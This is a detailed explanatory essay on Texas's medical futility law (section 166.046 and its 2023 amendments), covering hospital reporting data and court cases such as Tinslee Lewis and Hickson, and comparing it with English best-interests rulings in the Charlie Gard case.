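A Texas doctor can refuse treatment without using the section 166.046 procedure. The Texas Health and Safety Code's immunity rules, *Liability for Failure to Effectuate Directive* (2024), then require life support only until there has been a "reasonable opportunity" to transfer the patient. But nobody can say in advance how long that is, and Pope explains that without the procedure, the doctor's protection depends on having met the professional standard of care, which a jury might dispute. A doctor who follows the procedure has firmer protection, and Pope thinks its requirements are precise enough for doctors to know when they have met them.

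HB 3162 also limited the procedure to patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate. The old wording covered requests from patients themselves, so a committee could in principle have overruled the man who is awake but can never leave intensive care. Section 166.046 no longer allows this. The rule for doctors who do not use the procedure has no such limit, so the change may not protect him completely.

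Do-not-resuscitate orders have separate rules. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023), an attending physician may issue one without the family's agreement or a committee's review if the patient will die within minutes to hours even with resuscitation, the order is medically appropriate, and it does not contradict what the patient said while competent. These conditions are close to physiological futility.

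### Can a committee weigh well-being but not quality of life?

Until 2023 the section used the words "medically inappropriate" without explaining them. A committee must now consider whether the treatment:

1. will prolong the natural process of dying or hasten death;
2. will cause substantial, irremediable and objectively measurable physical pain that its benefit does not outweigh;
3. will seriously worsen life-threatening medical problems, again without enough benefit to outweigh this;
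4. is consistent with the prevailing standard of care;
5. is contrary to the patient's clearly documented desires.

The committee must also consider the patient's "well-being", but it "may not make any judgment on the patient's quality of life". Under the section, a decision based on any of the five considerations does not count as such a judgment.

Well-being usually means how well someone's life is going for them, and quality of life means much the same, so the two instructions seem to conflict. A committee could reconcile them by separating what treatment does to a patient from the condition the patient lives in. For example, it could count the distress of a breathing tube as harm to Mr Mugler's well-being without asking whether life in his condition is worth living.

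The distinction works while the committee is only listing harms. But the second consideration requires it to weigh pain against benefit, and the main benefit of a ventilator is more life. The committee cannot decide whether a month of pain outweighs a month of life without judging what that month is worth to the patient. If he is awake and looks forward to visits, he gains more from it than if he is barely conscious. The committee could rely on his own opinion if he left one, but few patients do.

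A permanently unconscious patient feels no pain, and the ventilator may not worsen any other condition. Some of these patients live for years, so it's hard to describe them all as dying. If the patient left no written refusal of treatment, the committee can rely only on the standard of care. That standard comes from the medical profession, whose reasons for limiting treatment of unconscious patients include a view about quality of life, as Kon and colleagues' definition shows. A Texas committee that adopted that definition would be relying on other people's judgment about quality of life, though legally it would not have made that judgment itself.

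The ban still has some effect. A committee can no longer write that a patient's life is too poor in quality to prolong, and it should reject a case in which the doctors offer no other reason. The hospital's immunity depends on having "complied with the procedures" in the section, so a careless sentence in the decision might give a family grounds to challenge it. The section does not say how many of the five considerations must count against treatment, or how strongly, so two committees could follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same patient.

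Under a separate rule, a committee may not consider a disability that the patient had before the current admission "unless the disability is relevant" to whether the treatment is medically appropriate. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) describes the rule more broadly, as a prohibition on considering disabilities. If a woman with cerebral palsy has pneumonia, her inability to walk should not count against ventilating her, but weak breathing muscles might. The rule doesn't cover brain damage that happens during the hospital stay, which is the main issue in many disputes.

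### Is the hearing fair?

Pope assessed the 1999 procedure against what American courts look for in a fair hearing, including an impartial decision-maker, an appeal, proper notice, a reasoned decision and criteria to guide it. HB 3162 later improved the last three by giving families more time to prepare, letting them learn the committee's reasoning, and giving the committee a list of things to consider. But the hospital still chooses the committee, and the section still gives courts no power to reverse the decision.

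In a 2004 survey of 200 Texas hospitals that Pope cites, 56% had a committee, separate from their ethics committee, that reviewed whether treatment was appropriate. Half of these committees had five or fewer members, most consisted entirely of doctors and administrators, and hardly any included someone from the community. Truog has called the Texas committees "hardly an impartial tribunal", partly because people who work in hospitals may share assumptions about which lives are worth prolonging that an unusual or unpopular family does not hold.

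The hospital may also have a financial interest in the decision. Pope describes the case of Kalilah Roberson-Reese, who needed a ventilator after amniotic fluid leaked into her lungs during a caesarean at Memorial Hermann Hospital in Houston. Her tracheal tube later fell out, and twenty minutes without oxygen caused serious brain damage. The hospital started the procedure within days. She had exhausted her benefits under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Pope writes that the hospital appeared to be trying to "bury mistakes". This remains an allegation. But even if every committee member acted honestly, they were deciding whether to end treatment that their own hospital had to pay for, after an accident for which it might be liable.

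The critical care societies' 2015 procedure includes an independent appeal for this reason, and Pope reports that the societies specifically rejected the Texas version as too unfair. Other legal commentators have complained that Texas gives more protection to tenants facing eviction. The mother of Tinslee Lewis, a baby on a ventilator, later went to court over whether the US Constitution requires more protection than the Texas procedure provides.

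Defenders of the Act think a court is the wrong place for these disputes because litigation is slow, expensive and public, and sets families against the people caring for their relative. Two of the Act's main authors, the doctor Robert Fine and the lawyer Thomas Mayo, describe its aim in Relias Media's *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* as a participatory and collaborative process based on accepting that nobody can postpone death indefinitely.

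Texas Alliance for Life strongly supports keeping and improving the process. It said in 2021 that every group from the original negotiations except Texas Right to Life still backed the Act. Its support makes the Act harder to dismiss as a law written for hospitals, since the group has no interest in saving them money, but that support does not make the committees more independent.

Hospitals make a similar case for the 2023 changes. The Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals* presents them as an agreement between hospitals, doctors, clergy and right-to-life groups that strengthens patients' rights and protects staff. Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'* describes a dozen negotiating meetings of three to five hours each. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *SUPPORT HB 3162* lists Texas Right to Life and the Coalition for Texans with Disabilities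 among the bill's supporters. According to Live Action, an anti-abortion group, Texas Right to Life still called for an end to the countdown and a guaranteed impartial review by a judge.

Supporters of the Act treat a failed search for a transfer as confirmation that the committee was right, but a hospital may also refuse a transfer because it has no bed or the patient has no insurance.

Committees appear to agree with the doctor in most cases, but not all. Pope cites published studies in which they agreed in more than 70% of cases. At Memorial Hermann they agreed in 30 of 34 cases, and the committee that Rubin and colleagues studied agreed every time. These rates can't show which decisions were right, because nobody reviewed the decisions independently. The case for independent review has been stronger since 2023, because a judge would now have statutory criteria to apply.

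### What hospitals reported before 2023

For its first 24 years the Act required no reporting, so the evidence comes from surveys and individual hospitals. Pope brings together the main results:

| Hospitals and period | Cases reviewed | Died while waiting | Transferred | Life support stopped after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baylor University Medical Center, first 16 months | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
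| Survey of 200 hospitals, 1999–2004 | 256 | 78 | 30 | 33 |
| 16 large hospitals, two to five years each | 65 | 22 | not given | 27 |
| Hospital association survey, 202 hospitals, 2007–2012 | 30 | 10 | 6 | at most 10 |
| Memorial Hermann, 2000–2013 | 34 | 7 | 4 | 15 |

The 2004 survey is the largest, but its outcomes add up to 265, nine more than the number of cases, so its figures are approximate. It reports that eight patients, only about 3% of the cases, improved enough for doctors to reassess the treatment. A hospital that had stopped treatment immediately might never have learned that these patients could improve. In another 71 cases, the family agreed to stop treatment.

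The best data on how far disputes usually go come from the 16 large hospitals. They counted 974 futility cases and used the procedure in 65, or about one in fifteen. In 27 of those 65 cases, they stopped treatment at the end of the procedure. Eleven hospitals supplied five years of data and five supplied two, for a total of 65 hospital-years, so each hospital used the procedure about once a year on average.

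Statewide estimates are much less certain. The hospital association's survey covered about a third of Texas hospitals, and scaling it up suggests that the procedure was used about 15 times a year and life support was withdrawn in five of those cases. Pope doubts that the survey was representative. Memorial Hermann alone averaged 2.4 cases a year, which would be a sixth of the estimated state total. The older survey found more than 50 cases a year but only six or seven withdrawals. Before 2023, Texas hospitals probably completed the procedure and stopped life support a handful of times a year, or perhaps a few dozen times if the large hospitals' figures are a better guide.

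### What the state has counted since

HB 3162 requires a hospital to file a report within 180 days of giving a family notice of a committee meeting. The report covers how long each stage took and whether the patient moved, died or had treatment withdrawn. It also gives the patient's age group, sex, race and insurance status. The state must publish totals by 1 April each year, but to protect patients' identities it breaks them down by these characteristics only once it has at least ten reports.

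The form does not record which side the committee took or what was wrong with the patient, so it will not settle the argument about fairness. No one can use the reports as evidence in a lawsuit against a doctor or hospital.

The first state report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), records no cases. It is dated April 2025 but covers only September to December 2023. The lack of recorded cases is very weak evidence that hospitals didn't use the procedure, because even a hospital that gave notice on 1 September 2023, the day the law took effect, could lawfully wait until 28 February 2024 to file.

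Pope describes the later reports, including one he dates to April 2026, in the Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026). He gives no totals, but writes that almost no hospitals are using the process. He doubts that disputes have become rarer and offers four possible explanations:

- Hospitals settle nearly all disputes informally, through better communication, ethics consultations and trials of treatment for a limited time.
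- Families give in because they know the hospital can eventually overrule them.
- Doctors give in because the procedure is cumbersome and attracts bad publicity.
- Hospitals are not filing reports, or are filing inaccurate ones.

The older data offer some support for the first three. At the 16 large hospitals, more than nine in ten disputes never reached the procedure, but that figure doesn't separate families that really agreed from any that saw no point in resisting. Baylor's experience suggests that the threat of the Act is not the only reason families agree. In the year before the Act, Baylor had 14 futility cases; 12 ended with the family agreeing and two with the patient's death. In the first 16 months afterwards, 29 of 36 families agreed promptly. Most Baylor families were therefore agreeing before the hospital had any power to overrule them, although so few cases from one hospital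 can't rule out that families elsewhere felt pressured.

There is better evidence that doctors give in. In the 2004 survey, 78 patients were still alive after the ten days, and hospitals continued treatment for 45 of them, even though they had completed the procedure and could have stopped with legal immunity. Fear of a lawsuit is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. Some hospitals may have been waiting for a transfer or for the family to agree.

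If use really has fallen to almost nothing since 2023, informal agreements alone are unlikely to explain the drop, because hospitals were already settling most disputes that way. The longer timetable and extra paperwork may have discouraged doctors from using the procedure. Hospitals may just as plausibly be underreporting, since the law's reporting section sets no penalty for filing nothing. Comparing the state's totals with the records of a few large hospitals would help show which explanation is right.

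### How Texas compares with other states

Nearly every state allows doctors to refuse some life-sustaining treatment, but few set out a detailed procedure for doing so. Of the 32 statutes that Piscitello and colleagues found to permit refusal on medical grounds, 28 required clinicians to cooperate with a transfer, but only 18 required them to tell the patient or surrogate about the decision. Only Colorado, Montana, Texas and Virginia required a committee review, and of these, only Texas and Virginia required hospitals to offer the family a chance to attend.

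Four states let doctors stop treatment when a transfer is impossible: Arkansas, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia. Virginia's procedure is the closest to the Texan one, with a committee, a second medical opinion, a 14-day wait and a right to court review. Arkansas and Tennessee require doctors to inform the family and help with a transfer, but Piscitello and colleagues list no second opinion or committee for either. Families in those two states have fewer formal protections than families in Texas, though the Texas Act has attracted much more criticism.

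Texas was also the only state to forbid judgments about quality of life and the only one to collect data on the patients involved. Piscitello and colleagues say futility decisions fall disproportionately on vulnerable patients, but no state's law addressed this disparity. The Texas data could eventually show whether it exists in decisions by Texas committees, but only if hospitals file enough reports for the state to publish the breakdown.

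## What have Texas families won and lost in court?

Under section 166.046, a Texas judge can give a family more time to find another hospital but cannot overturn the committee's decision. A family that wants more than an extension has to show that the procedure is unconstitutional or that the hospital broke some other law. Sun Hudson's mother asked only for more time and lost. Relatives of Chris Dunn and Tinslee Lewis argued that the procedure is unconstitutional, and Michael Hickson's family has relied partly on federal disability law.

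### Sun Hudson

Sun Hudson had thanatophoric dysplasia, a genetic disorder of the skeleton that leaves the chest too small for the lungs to grow properly. Justice Birdwell described the disease as inevitably fatal in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, the 2020 judgment in the Lewis case, which also reviews earlier cases. Texas Children's Hospital in Houston wanted to stop Sun's ventilator. In 2005 his mother asked a court to postpone this while she looked for someone willing to continue the treatment. She did not challenge the Act.

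The trial court refused to allow more time. An appeal court reversed that ruling because of an error over whether the judge should have stepped aside, but Sun's mother lost again at the second hearing. The court found no reasonable expectation that another provider would take Sun if it allowed more time. The hospital removed the ventilator the next day, and he died.

The Act made this result hard to avoid, because any hospital his mother approached would see the same fatal diagnosis.

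### Chris Dunn

In October 2015 Chris Dunn, aged 46, entered Houston Methodist Hospital with a failing liver and kidneys and a mass on his pancreas that doctors suspected was cancer. He needed a ventilator, and his doctors did not expect him to recover. His divorced parents disagreed, with his father accepting comfort care and his mother, Evelyn Kelly, wanting treatment to continue. When the committee sided with the doctors, she sued to stop them from withdrawing treatment and asked the court to declare the procedure unconstitutional. A video that her supporters released appeared to show Dunn, awake on the ventilator, gesturing that he wanted to live.

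The hospital agreed to keep treating him while the case went on, and did so until he died that December. Kelly got the treatment she wanted but no ruling on the Act. The trial court dismissed her claim, and in 2019 a Houston appeal court upheld the dismissal because his death had ended the dispute.

Birdwell describes a similar case from 2007. A sixteen-month-old in Austin had Leigh's disease, a fatal disorder that gradually destroys brain function. The mother challenged the Act and won a temporary order, but the child died before the hearing. Because a constitutional case can take years, patients in these disputes, who may live only weeks, can die before it is decided.

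### Tinslee Lewis

Tinslee Lewis lived long enough for an appeal court to consider the procedure. She was born eight weeks early in February 2019 with a severe form of Ebstein's anomaly, a heart defect. Her heart filled about 90% of her chest, compared with 40–50% in a healthy newborn, and had compressed her lungs. Surgeons at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth operated several times. The ventilator scarred her lungs, and the blood vessels in them could clamp shut when she became agitated, a crisis that even a nappy change might set off. After an especially bad crisis in July 2019, she needed the ventilator continuously, and doctors kept her deeply sedated.

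Tinslee's doctors concluded that no further surgery could help, that she would not improve, and that she was suffering. Her mother, Trinity Lewis, did not agree that Tinslee was suffering as they described, and her faith led her to believe the doctors had missed a solution. Boston Children's Hospital and Texas Children's Hospital reviewed the records, agreed that more surgery would not help, and declined to take Tinslee as a patient.

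On Friday 25 October the hospital gave Lewis written notice of a committee meeting the following Wednesday. Of the 22 members who attended, 19 worked for the hospital. The committee heard from the attending physician, Lewis and her father, then deliberated in private for 30 to 45 minutes and voted unanimously to stop treatment. Lewis received the written decision late the next evening, which left her six business days to find another hospital. No other hospital accepted Tinslee. On the tenth and last day Lewis sued, although she praised the hospital's care.

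She asked the court to forbid the withdrawal and declare section 166.046 unconstitutional. The trial court temporarily blocked the withdrawal, then refused to extend the block until trial. In July 2020 the Fort Worth Court of Appeals reversed that refusal by two votes to one.

### When a private hospital counts as the state

Lewis argued that the procedure took away her daughter's right to life, and her own right to make medical decisions for her child, without due process of law. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process restrains states, not private organisations, and Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute Lewis used, has the same limit. Cook Children's is a private hospital, so she had to show that it was a "state actor". One way was to show that it performed a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed. Courts have counted running elections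 as such a function, but not running nursing homes or supplying electricity.

Birdwell, writing for the majority, accepted that most decisions by private doctors are not state action. The US Supreme Court had held in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that nursing homes were not state actors when they moved publicly funded patients to lower levels of care. Birdwell thought the decision to end a child's life support was different because it overruled a parent. Outside an emergency, a Texas doctor who wants to treat a child against the parents' wishes needs a court order. The court then exercises the state's role as guardian of people who cannot protect themselves, known as *parens patriae*. Section 166.046 let a doctor and a hospital committee overrule a parent without a court, so in Birdwell's view Texas had given them a power that belonged to the state alone.

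Birdwell illustrated this with a hypothetical heart and lung transplant. If doctors thought it gave Tinslee a reasonable chance of full recovery and her mother refused, they would have to ask the state to seek a court order. He saw no reason why doctors should need the state's authority to keep a child alive against a parent's wishes but not to let her die against those wishes.

The two situations are less alike than he suggested. A surgeon who operates without consent commits a battery, so someone with authority must consent for the child. Parents can refuse a treatment, but they ordinarily cannot compel a particular doctor to provide one. Cook Children's made the related argument that the Act only restated a doctor's long-standing right to withdraw from a case.

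Birdwell persuasively answered that Texas courts had let doctors leave a patient who still needed care only if the patient had a reasonable chance to find another doctor. Neither he nor the hospital could find a Texas decision that let a doctor leave when no other doctor was available and the patient would die as a result. The hospital also had no such right of its own, since Texas generally forbids hospitals to practise medicine, yet the Act gave its committee the final say.

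The majority's second ground would cover adults as well as children. Texas's laws on homicide, assisted suicide and wrongful death determine which ways of causing death are lawful, and the Act protects hospitals from liability when they follow its procedure. Birdwell concluded that a committee using the Act was exercising the state's power to define a lawful process of dying.

Justice Gabriel (2020) dissented in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, arguing that the state's interest in a decision does not make the state responsible for it. Texas offered immunity to hospitals that followed certain steps but did not tell the committee what to conclude. This argument fits *Blum* better than the majority's view does, because the nursing homes in *Blum* also followed government rules for reviewing patients and still made their own medical judgments. But as Birdwell pointed out, *Blum* did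 not involve ending life support over a family's objection.

Gabriel's argument that the decision is private rested partly on the state not having set the standard for it. Since the 2023 amendments, Texas has given committees a list of things to consider. A family could argue that this makes the decision more like the state's own, though the committee still decides how to weigh the items on that list.

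### What was unfair about the hearing

Once the majority had treated Cook Children's as a state actor, it considered whether Lewis had received due process. American courts weigh the importance of what a person could lose, the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake, and the government's reasons for not providing more protection. Birdwell compared her position with two other Texas proceedings:

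| | Parent under section 166.046, 2019 | Parent in a state case to end parental rights | Doctor facing professional review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 48 hours | Actual notice of hearings and trial | At least 30 days before the hearing |
| Lawyer | No guaranteed right | Appointed lawyer if the parent cannot pay | Lawyer of the doctor's choice |
| Evidence | No guaranteed chance to present a contrary medical opinion | Right to examine and cross-examine witnesses | Right to call and cross-examine witnesses |
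| Who decides | The hospital's committee | A court | An agreed arbitrator, or a hearing officer or panel not in direct competition with the doctor |

A surgeon at risk of losing hospital privileges had more protection than Lewis did when her daughter's life was at stake. Birdwell also objected that "medically inappropriate" gave the committee no objective standard. Courts in several other states allow a child's life support to be withdrawn only if there is clear and convincing evidence that this is in the child's best interests, at least when the parents cannot legally make the decision. The Texas committee had no burden of proof to meet. The 2023 amendments address only some of these criticisms, because the hospital still chooses the committee.

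The majority found only that Lewis had shown a probable right to succeed, and it told the trial court to keep the treatment going until a trial. It did not strike down section 166.046. Gabriel warned against reading the judgment as a final ruling on the hospital's status or the fairness of the procedure.

In October 2020, the Texas Supreme Court declined to review the temporary order. The U.S. Supreme Court did the same in January 2021, according to its docket for *Cook Children's Medical Center v. T. L* (2020). Neither refusal endorsed the majority's reasoning. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy think tank that links the case to later efforts to amend the Act, overstates the temporary order when it writes that the rulings affirmed parents' right "to pursue life for their children".

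### Why medical groups objected

The Texas Medical Association, the Texas Hospital Association and other medical groups filed briefs defending the Act's constitutionality. Their allies outside medicine included the state's Catholic bishops, Texas Alliance for Life and a disability coalition. The Texas Attorney General sided with the mother and argued against the state's own statute.

In The Texas Tribune's *Texas anti-abortion activists take on baby Tinslee's life support case* (2020), medical experts said that continued treatment was hurting Tinslee and that doctors needed legal protection to make such decisions. On her first birthday she was heavily sedated, swollen and partially paralysed. If using the Act exposed a hospital to a federal civil rights suit, the protection doctors valued would be much weaker.

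Cook Children's Medical Center (2020) argued to the state's highest court that a hospital does not take on the state's role as guardian by refusing treatment, that immunity does not make a private hospital's actions those of the state, and that the ruling created an "unprecedented constitutional right to medical treatment". The last objection goes too far, because the majority required a fairer process before a hospital stopped treatment already under way, and a hospital could still win after that process. But the order did require Cook Children's to continue, for an unknown length of time, treatment that its doctors thought was harming the child.

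### What Tinslee's survival shows

Tinslee went home on 7 April 2022, aged three. Texas Right to Life, which had campaigned for her, said her health had "steadily improved", according to the Associated Press' *Texas girl at center of life support battle leaves hospital* (2022). The hospital had said earlier that she no longer needed intubation and could spend several hours a day in a wheelchair, according to The Dallas Express.

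Tinslee Lewis's mother said her daughter was doing well but did not say whether she still used a respirator, according to WBAP's *Tinslee Lewis Released from Hospital after Long Battle to Keep Her Alive* (2022). These accounts date from April 2022, so they do not cover her condition since then.

The forecast was wrong in her case. Her attending physician had testified that she would probably die within six months even with treatment, and the doctors had seen no likelihood that she would improve, but she went home more than 29 months after the committee's vote. If the doctors had removed the ventilator in November 2019, she would almost certainly have died, and her death would have seemed to confirm the prognosis.

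This mistake happened even though other hospitals agreed. Boston Children's and Texas Children's may have been right that surgery could do nothing more for her heart and lungs, but that did not show whether other treatment could get her well enough to leave the hospital. Her case is a reason not to treat a failed search for a transfer as proof that the committee was right.

A child's outliving the forecast is weak evidence that the committee judged badly on what it knew. If such forecasts are right 95% of the time, one child in twenty will outlive them, so one survivor is not enough to tell whether they are right 95% of the time or 60%.

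The committee had given reasons besides life expectancy. Its letter to Lewis said that treatment could not restore Tinslee's health and that continuing it could achieve no other medical benefit. The first claim may still be true, but the second is now hard to defend unless going home does not count as a medical benefit.

Even someone who knew that she would go home might think the earlier months of sedation and repeated crises were too much to put her through. Her survival also doesn't settle whether the money was well spent. Her care had cost Medicaid $24 million by May 2021, according to court documents cited by The Dallas Express, but the committee did not give cost as a reason for stopping treatment.

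### Michael Hickson

Michael Hickson's wife, Melissa, objected when doctors at St. David's South Austin Medical Center stopped his treatment in June 2020, but she had no legal authority to decide for him. One of his sisters had contested her application to become his guardian, and a court had appointed the organisation Family Eldercare as temporary guardian while that dispute was pending. The hospital says Family Eldercare consented to stopping treatment. Hickson's case is therefore a poor test of the Act, whose procedure applies when a doctor refuses a decision made by or for the patient.

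The family's allegations appear in Judge Jones (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's 25 February ruling in *Hickson v. St. David's Healthcare Partnership*. The trial court had dismissed several claims at an early stage, so the appeal judges had to assume that the factual allegations behind those claims were true, and no court has yet decided whether they are.

According to the family, Hickson had a cardiac arrest in 2017 that caused a brain injury, and the efforts to revive him damaged his spinal cord. He was quadriplegic and had poor short-term memory, but he laughed at jokes, did maths with his children and sang with them. His injury made him prone to infections, but he had recovered from them several times. He returned to the hospital in June 2020 with pneumonia, a urinary infection, sepsis and suspected COVID-19. On arrival, staff used an early warning score to estimate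 his chance of survival at 70%.

The family says he began to recover, but his doctors ordered antibiotics, food and fluids stopped and moved him to hospice care. One doctor allegedly told Melissa that her husband had little quality of life because of his paralysis and brain injury, and that other patients receiving aggressive treatment could walk and talk. Three days later his condition improved, and staff questioned whether hospice was still appropriate. The family says the hospital never restarted life-sustaining treatment. A hospice nurse reduced his tube feeding to a trickle, he still received no fluids, and he died.

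The hospital gives a different account. Its lawyer, Costa (2026), wrote in *Application for an Extension of Time* that the doctors had concluded further curative treatment would be futile. The hospital's chief medical officer had earlier said that several of Hickson's organs were failing. If that was his condition when treatment stopped, the score from his arrival is a poor guide to his chances by then.

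### Disability as a reason to refuse treatment

The Hicksons sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids organisations that receive federal money to discriminate against an otherwise qualified person "solely" because of disability. They also sued under a section of the Affordable Care Act that applies the same rule to healthcare. The trial court had held that medical treatment decisions could never break these laws. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and let the claims proceed. Jones gave examples of decisions that could break them, such as a doctor refusing flu medicine to a patient because the patient is blind, or refusing to set a broken arm because the patient has diabetes.

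St. David's argues that these laws should not apply when the disability is related to the illness that needs treatment, as Hickson's paralysis was to his infections. Costa wrote that no other federal appeals court had allowed such a claim. Jones's examples do not fully answer the hospital's argument, because blindness has nothing to do with flu. In Hickson's case, a doctor could legitimately consider the paralysis if, for instance, it made another bout of pneumonia likely or made antibiotics less likely to work.

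But the doctor's alleged explanation was that Hickson could not walk or talk like other patients. If that was the reason, his disability made his survival seem less worth achieving, rather than helping to predict whether antibiotics would work. A court can distinguish these two uses of disability even when the disability and the illness are connected. The Arc's *Hickson v. St. David's Healthcare Partnership* (2025), a brief supporting the family, argues that bias of this kind is widespread in healthcare.

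The family's case is still hard to prove. The law requires disability to be the sole reason for the refusal, so evidence that the doctors also relied on organ failure could defeat the claim. The Fifth Circuit also held in an earlier case that these two statutes do not allow damages for emotional distress, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the Supreme Court affirmed that ruling in 2022. But the Fifth Circuit revived Melissa Hickson's separate claim under Texas law that the hospital had inflicted severe distress on her, partly by restricting her contact with her dying husband. It also let the family rewrite its claim that the doctors had not properly informed the guardian.

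The court rejected the argument that the hospital and its doctors were state actors. A guardian represents the patient, not Texas, even though a court appoints the guardian. Jones read the Lewis judgment as covering decisions made for a child against the parents' wishes, but the Hicksons had not alleged that the doctors acted against the guardian's wishes. Under this reading, the families of adults can make little use of the Lewis judgment, at least in federal court.

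In March 2026, St. David's and one of the doctors asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hospital, Doctor Seek Re-Do of Patient Disability Bias Appeal* (2026). The court refused on 25 June. On 1 September, the hospital asked for an extra month, until 23 October, to petition the Supreme Court. In early September, the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. David's Healthcare Partnership v. Hickson* (2026) listed that request but no ruling.

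The disability ruling could also affect hospitals that do use the Texas procedure. On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court held that a state cannot grant immunity from federal disability claims, according to the legal news report Mealey's *Supreme Court* (2025). The case concerns a man who claims that physical therapy providers refused to treat his back pain because he has HIV. A Texas hospital could follow every step of section 166.046 and still have to defend against a claim like the Hicksons', and the committee's written reasons might be the family's best evidence.

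## Why did the courts overrule the parents of Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans?

The parents of Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans, two English babies on ventilators, both found doctors abroad who would take their sons, but English judges would not let the boys go. An English judge decides whether the treatment is good for the child, whichever hospital would provide it. In Texas, a family that finds another hospital willing to take the patient has usually won the dispute, and a judge hearing a request for more time considers whether a transfer is likely.

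### How a child's case reaches a judge

Parents in England normally make medical decisions for their children, and a hospital cannot overrule them on its own authority. If they will not agree to stop life support, the hospital applies to the Family Division of the High Court for a declaration that stopping it would be lawful and in the child's best interests. The declaration confirms that doctors may stop life support but doesn't order them to.

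The court's power has two sources, as Lady Hale explained in the Supreme Court's reasons in the Gard case, *Determination of application for permission to appeal* (2017). One is the High Court's inherent jurisdiction to protect children, which resembles the *parens patriae* power at issue in Tinslee Lewis's case. The other is the Children Act 1989, which makes the child's welfare the "paramount consideration" when a court decides a question about a child's upbringing.

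The child becomes a party to the case, separate from the parents and the hospital. A public body that represents children in the family courts provides a guardian, who investigates and instructs a lawyer for the child. Doctors and parents give evidence, and the parents can call their own expert. In both cases, the judge also visited the child. The parents can seek an appeal after the ruling, and Great Ormond Street Hospital agreed to keep treating Charlie while his parents sought theirs.

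This hearing is much fuller than the one a Texas committee provides, and the judge has no ties to the hospital. Its main weakness is that parents may lack legal help. In the High Court's *Gard (A Child), Re* (2017), Mr Justice Francis complained that parents can get legal aid when the state seeks orders in care cases, but may have none when a hospital asks to switch off their child's ventilator. Charlie's parents had lawyers who worked for free. Alfie's father, who left school at 16 and trained as a plasterer, parted with his solicitors shortly before the trial and questioned the medical experts himself. The judge thought he did so extraordinarily well, but a fair hearing should not depend on a parent's ability to question experts.

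### What best interests means for a child

Francis set out the test in the High Court's *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors* (2017), drawing on earlier cases. A judge starts with a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life, which can give way if the child's pleasures and quality of life are small enough and the pain and other burdens great enough. The judge considers the child's emotional as well as medical interests, and one recommended method is to draw up a balance sheet. The judge must try to see the question from the child's point of view, and does not ask whether the parents or doctors are being reasonable.

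Parents' opinions count mainly as evidence. Charlie's mother estimated she had spent 3,200 hours with him, so she might notice things a consultant would miss. If she said he enjoyed being tickled, the judge could put that on the balance sheet as a pleasure. But her own wish to keep him alive counted only so far as it helped to show what their relationship was worth to him.

An English judge therefore has to assess the patient's quality of life, which a Texas committee may not do. The judge must also apply a rule from the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Aintree v James*, a case about an adult. Medical treatment interferes with a person's body, so the court asks whether giving it is in the patient's interests. If it isn't, doctors may not lawfully give it.

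This rule can conflict with the presumption in favour of life. Under the presumption, anyone who wants to stop treatment has to show that its burdens outweigh the value of staying alive, whereas under *James* anyone who wants to continue has to show that treatment does the patient some good. The two usually lead to the same answer, because being alive is usually good for the patient, but they may not when a child feels nothing. Treatment causes such a child no suffering that could outweigh the value of staying alive, but it also does the child no good unless life is valuable in itself.

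### Charlie's illness and the proposed therapy

Charlie was born on 4 August 2016 and at first seemed healthy. On 11 October he was admitted to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London with shallow breathing. He had inherited a faulty copy of the RRM2B gene from each parent. Cells need this gene to maintain the DNA in their mitochondria, the structures that turn food and oxygen into energy. Patients with his disease, mitochondrial DNA depletion syndrome, have less than 35% of the normal amount of this DNA, and a sample of Charlie's muscle had 6%.

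Charlie Gard was deaf from birth, and his disease left him unable to breathe on his own or move his arms and legs. In November the hospital's ethics committee advised against a tracheostomy because his doctors already thought his quality of life was too poor to justify long-term ventilation. He began having seizures in December.

Charlie's mother learned of nucleoside therapy, a powder mixed into the patient's feed that supplies building blocks for mitochondrial DNA. An American neurologist, Dr Hirano, and his collaborators had given it to 18 patients with a mutation in a different gene from his, TK2. All were alive, some had become stronger, and four out of eight had cut their time on ventilators. But TK2 disease mainly weakens muscles, and none of the 18 had Charlie's kind of brain disease.

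There was also some evidence from mice with the TK2 mutation. Hirano told the court that treatment had lengthened their lives, apparently from 13 days to 36. The judgment describes this as a gain of about 4% of a normal mouse's lifespan, which understates the effect, since the treated mice lived nearly three times as long as untreated ones. But nobody had tried the therapy on a mouse or a child with Charlie's mutation. The drugs could also help his brain only if enough of them passed into it from the blood, and nobody had shown that this happened in humans.

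Great Ormond Street was at first willing to try the therapy. A professor there drafted an application to the ethics committee, which was due to meet on 13 January 2017, and surgeons provisionally scheduled a tracheostomy for the 16th. Then, on about 9 January, Charlie began having seizures again, and they continued on and off until the 27th. His doctors concluded that he now had severe brain damage, and on the 13th they told his parents that the therapy would only prolong his suffering.

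The doctors' evidence that Charlie had brain damage was partly indirect. A scan in early January had shown no major structural damage, so they relied largely on recordings of his brain's electrical activity and on his failure to respond to people around him. His mother objected that he had been sedated during the latest recording. The doctors also saw no sign of a sleep cycle, but she said she could tell when he was asleep.

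The parents' own expert, Hirano, agreed with the hospital on almost every point. He had not examined Charlie, but he changed his view when he saw the latest recording and said the boy was probably in the terminal stage of his illness. He called the chance of helping Charlie's brain "low, but not zero" and accepted that he could not tell a small chance from a vanishingly small one. He still offered the treatment because the alternative was death.

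### Did Charlie feel pain?

A nurse who had spent over 200 hours at Charlie's bedside said it was impossible to know whether he felt pain, pleasure or comfort. The hospital's main expert, whom the court called Professor A, said nobody had demonstrated that Charlie felt pain, but that he probably did, and that his suffering was more than slight. Charlie regularly had fluid suctioned from his airways, and the tape on his face had left a sore on his neck.

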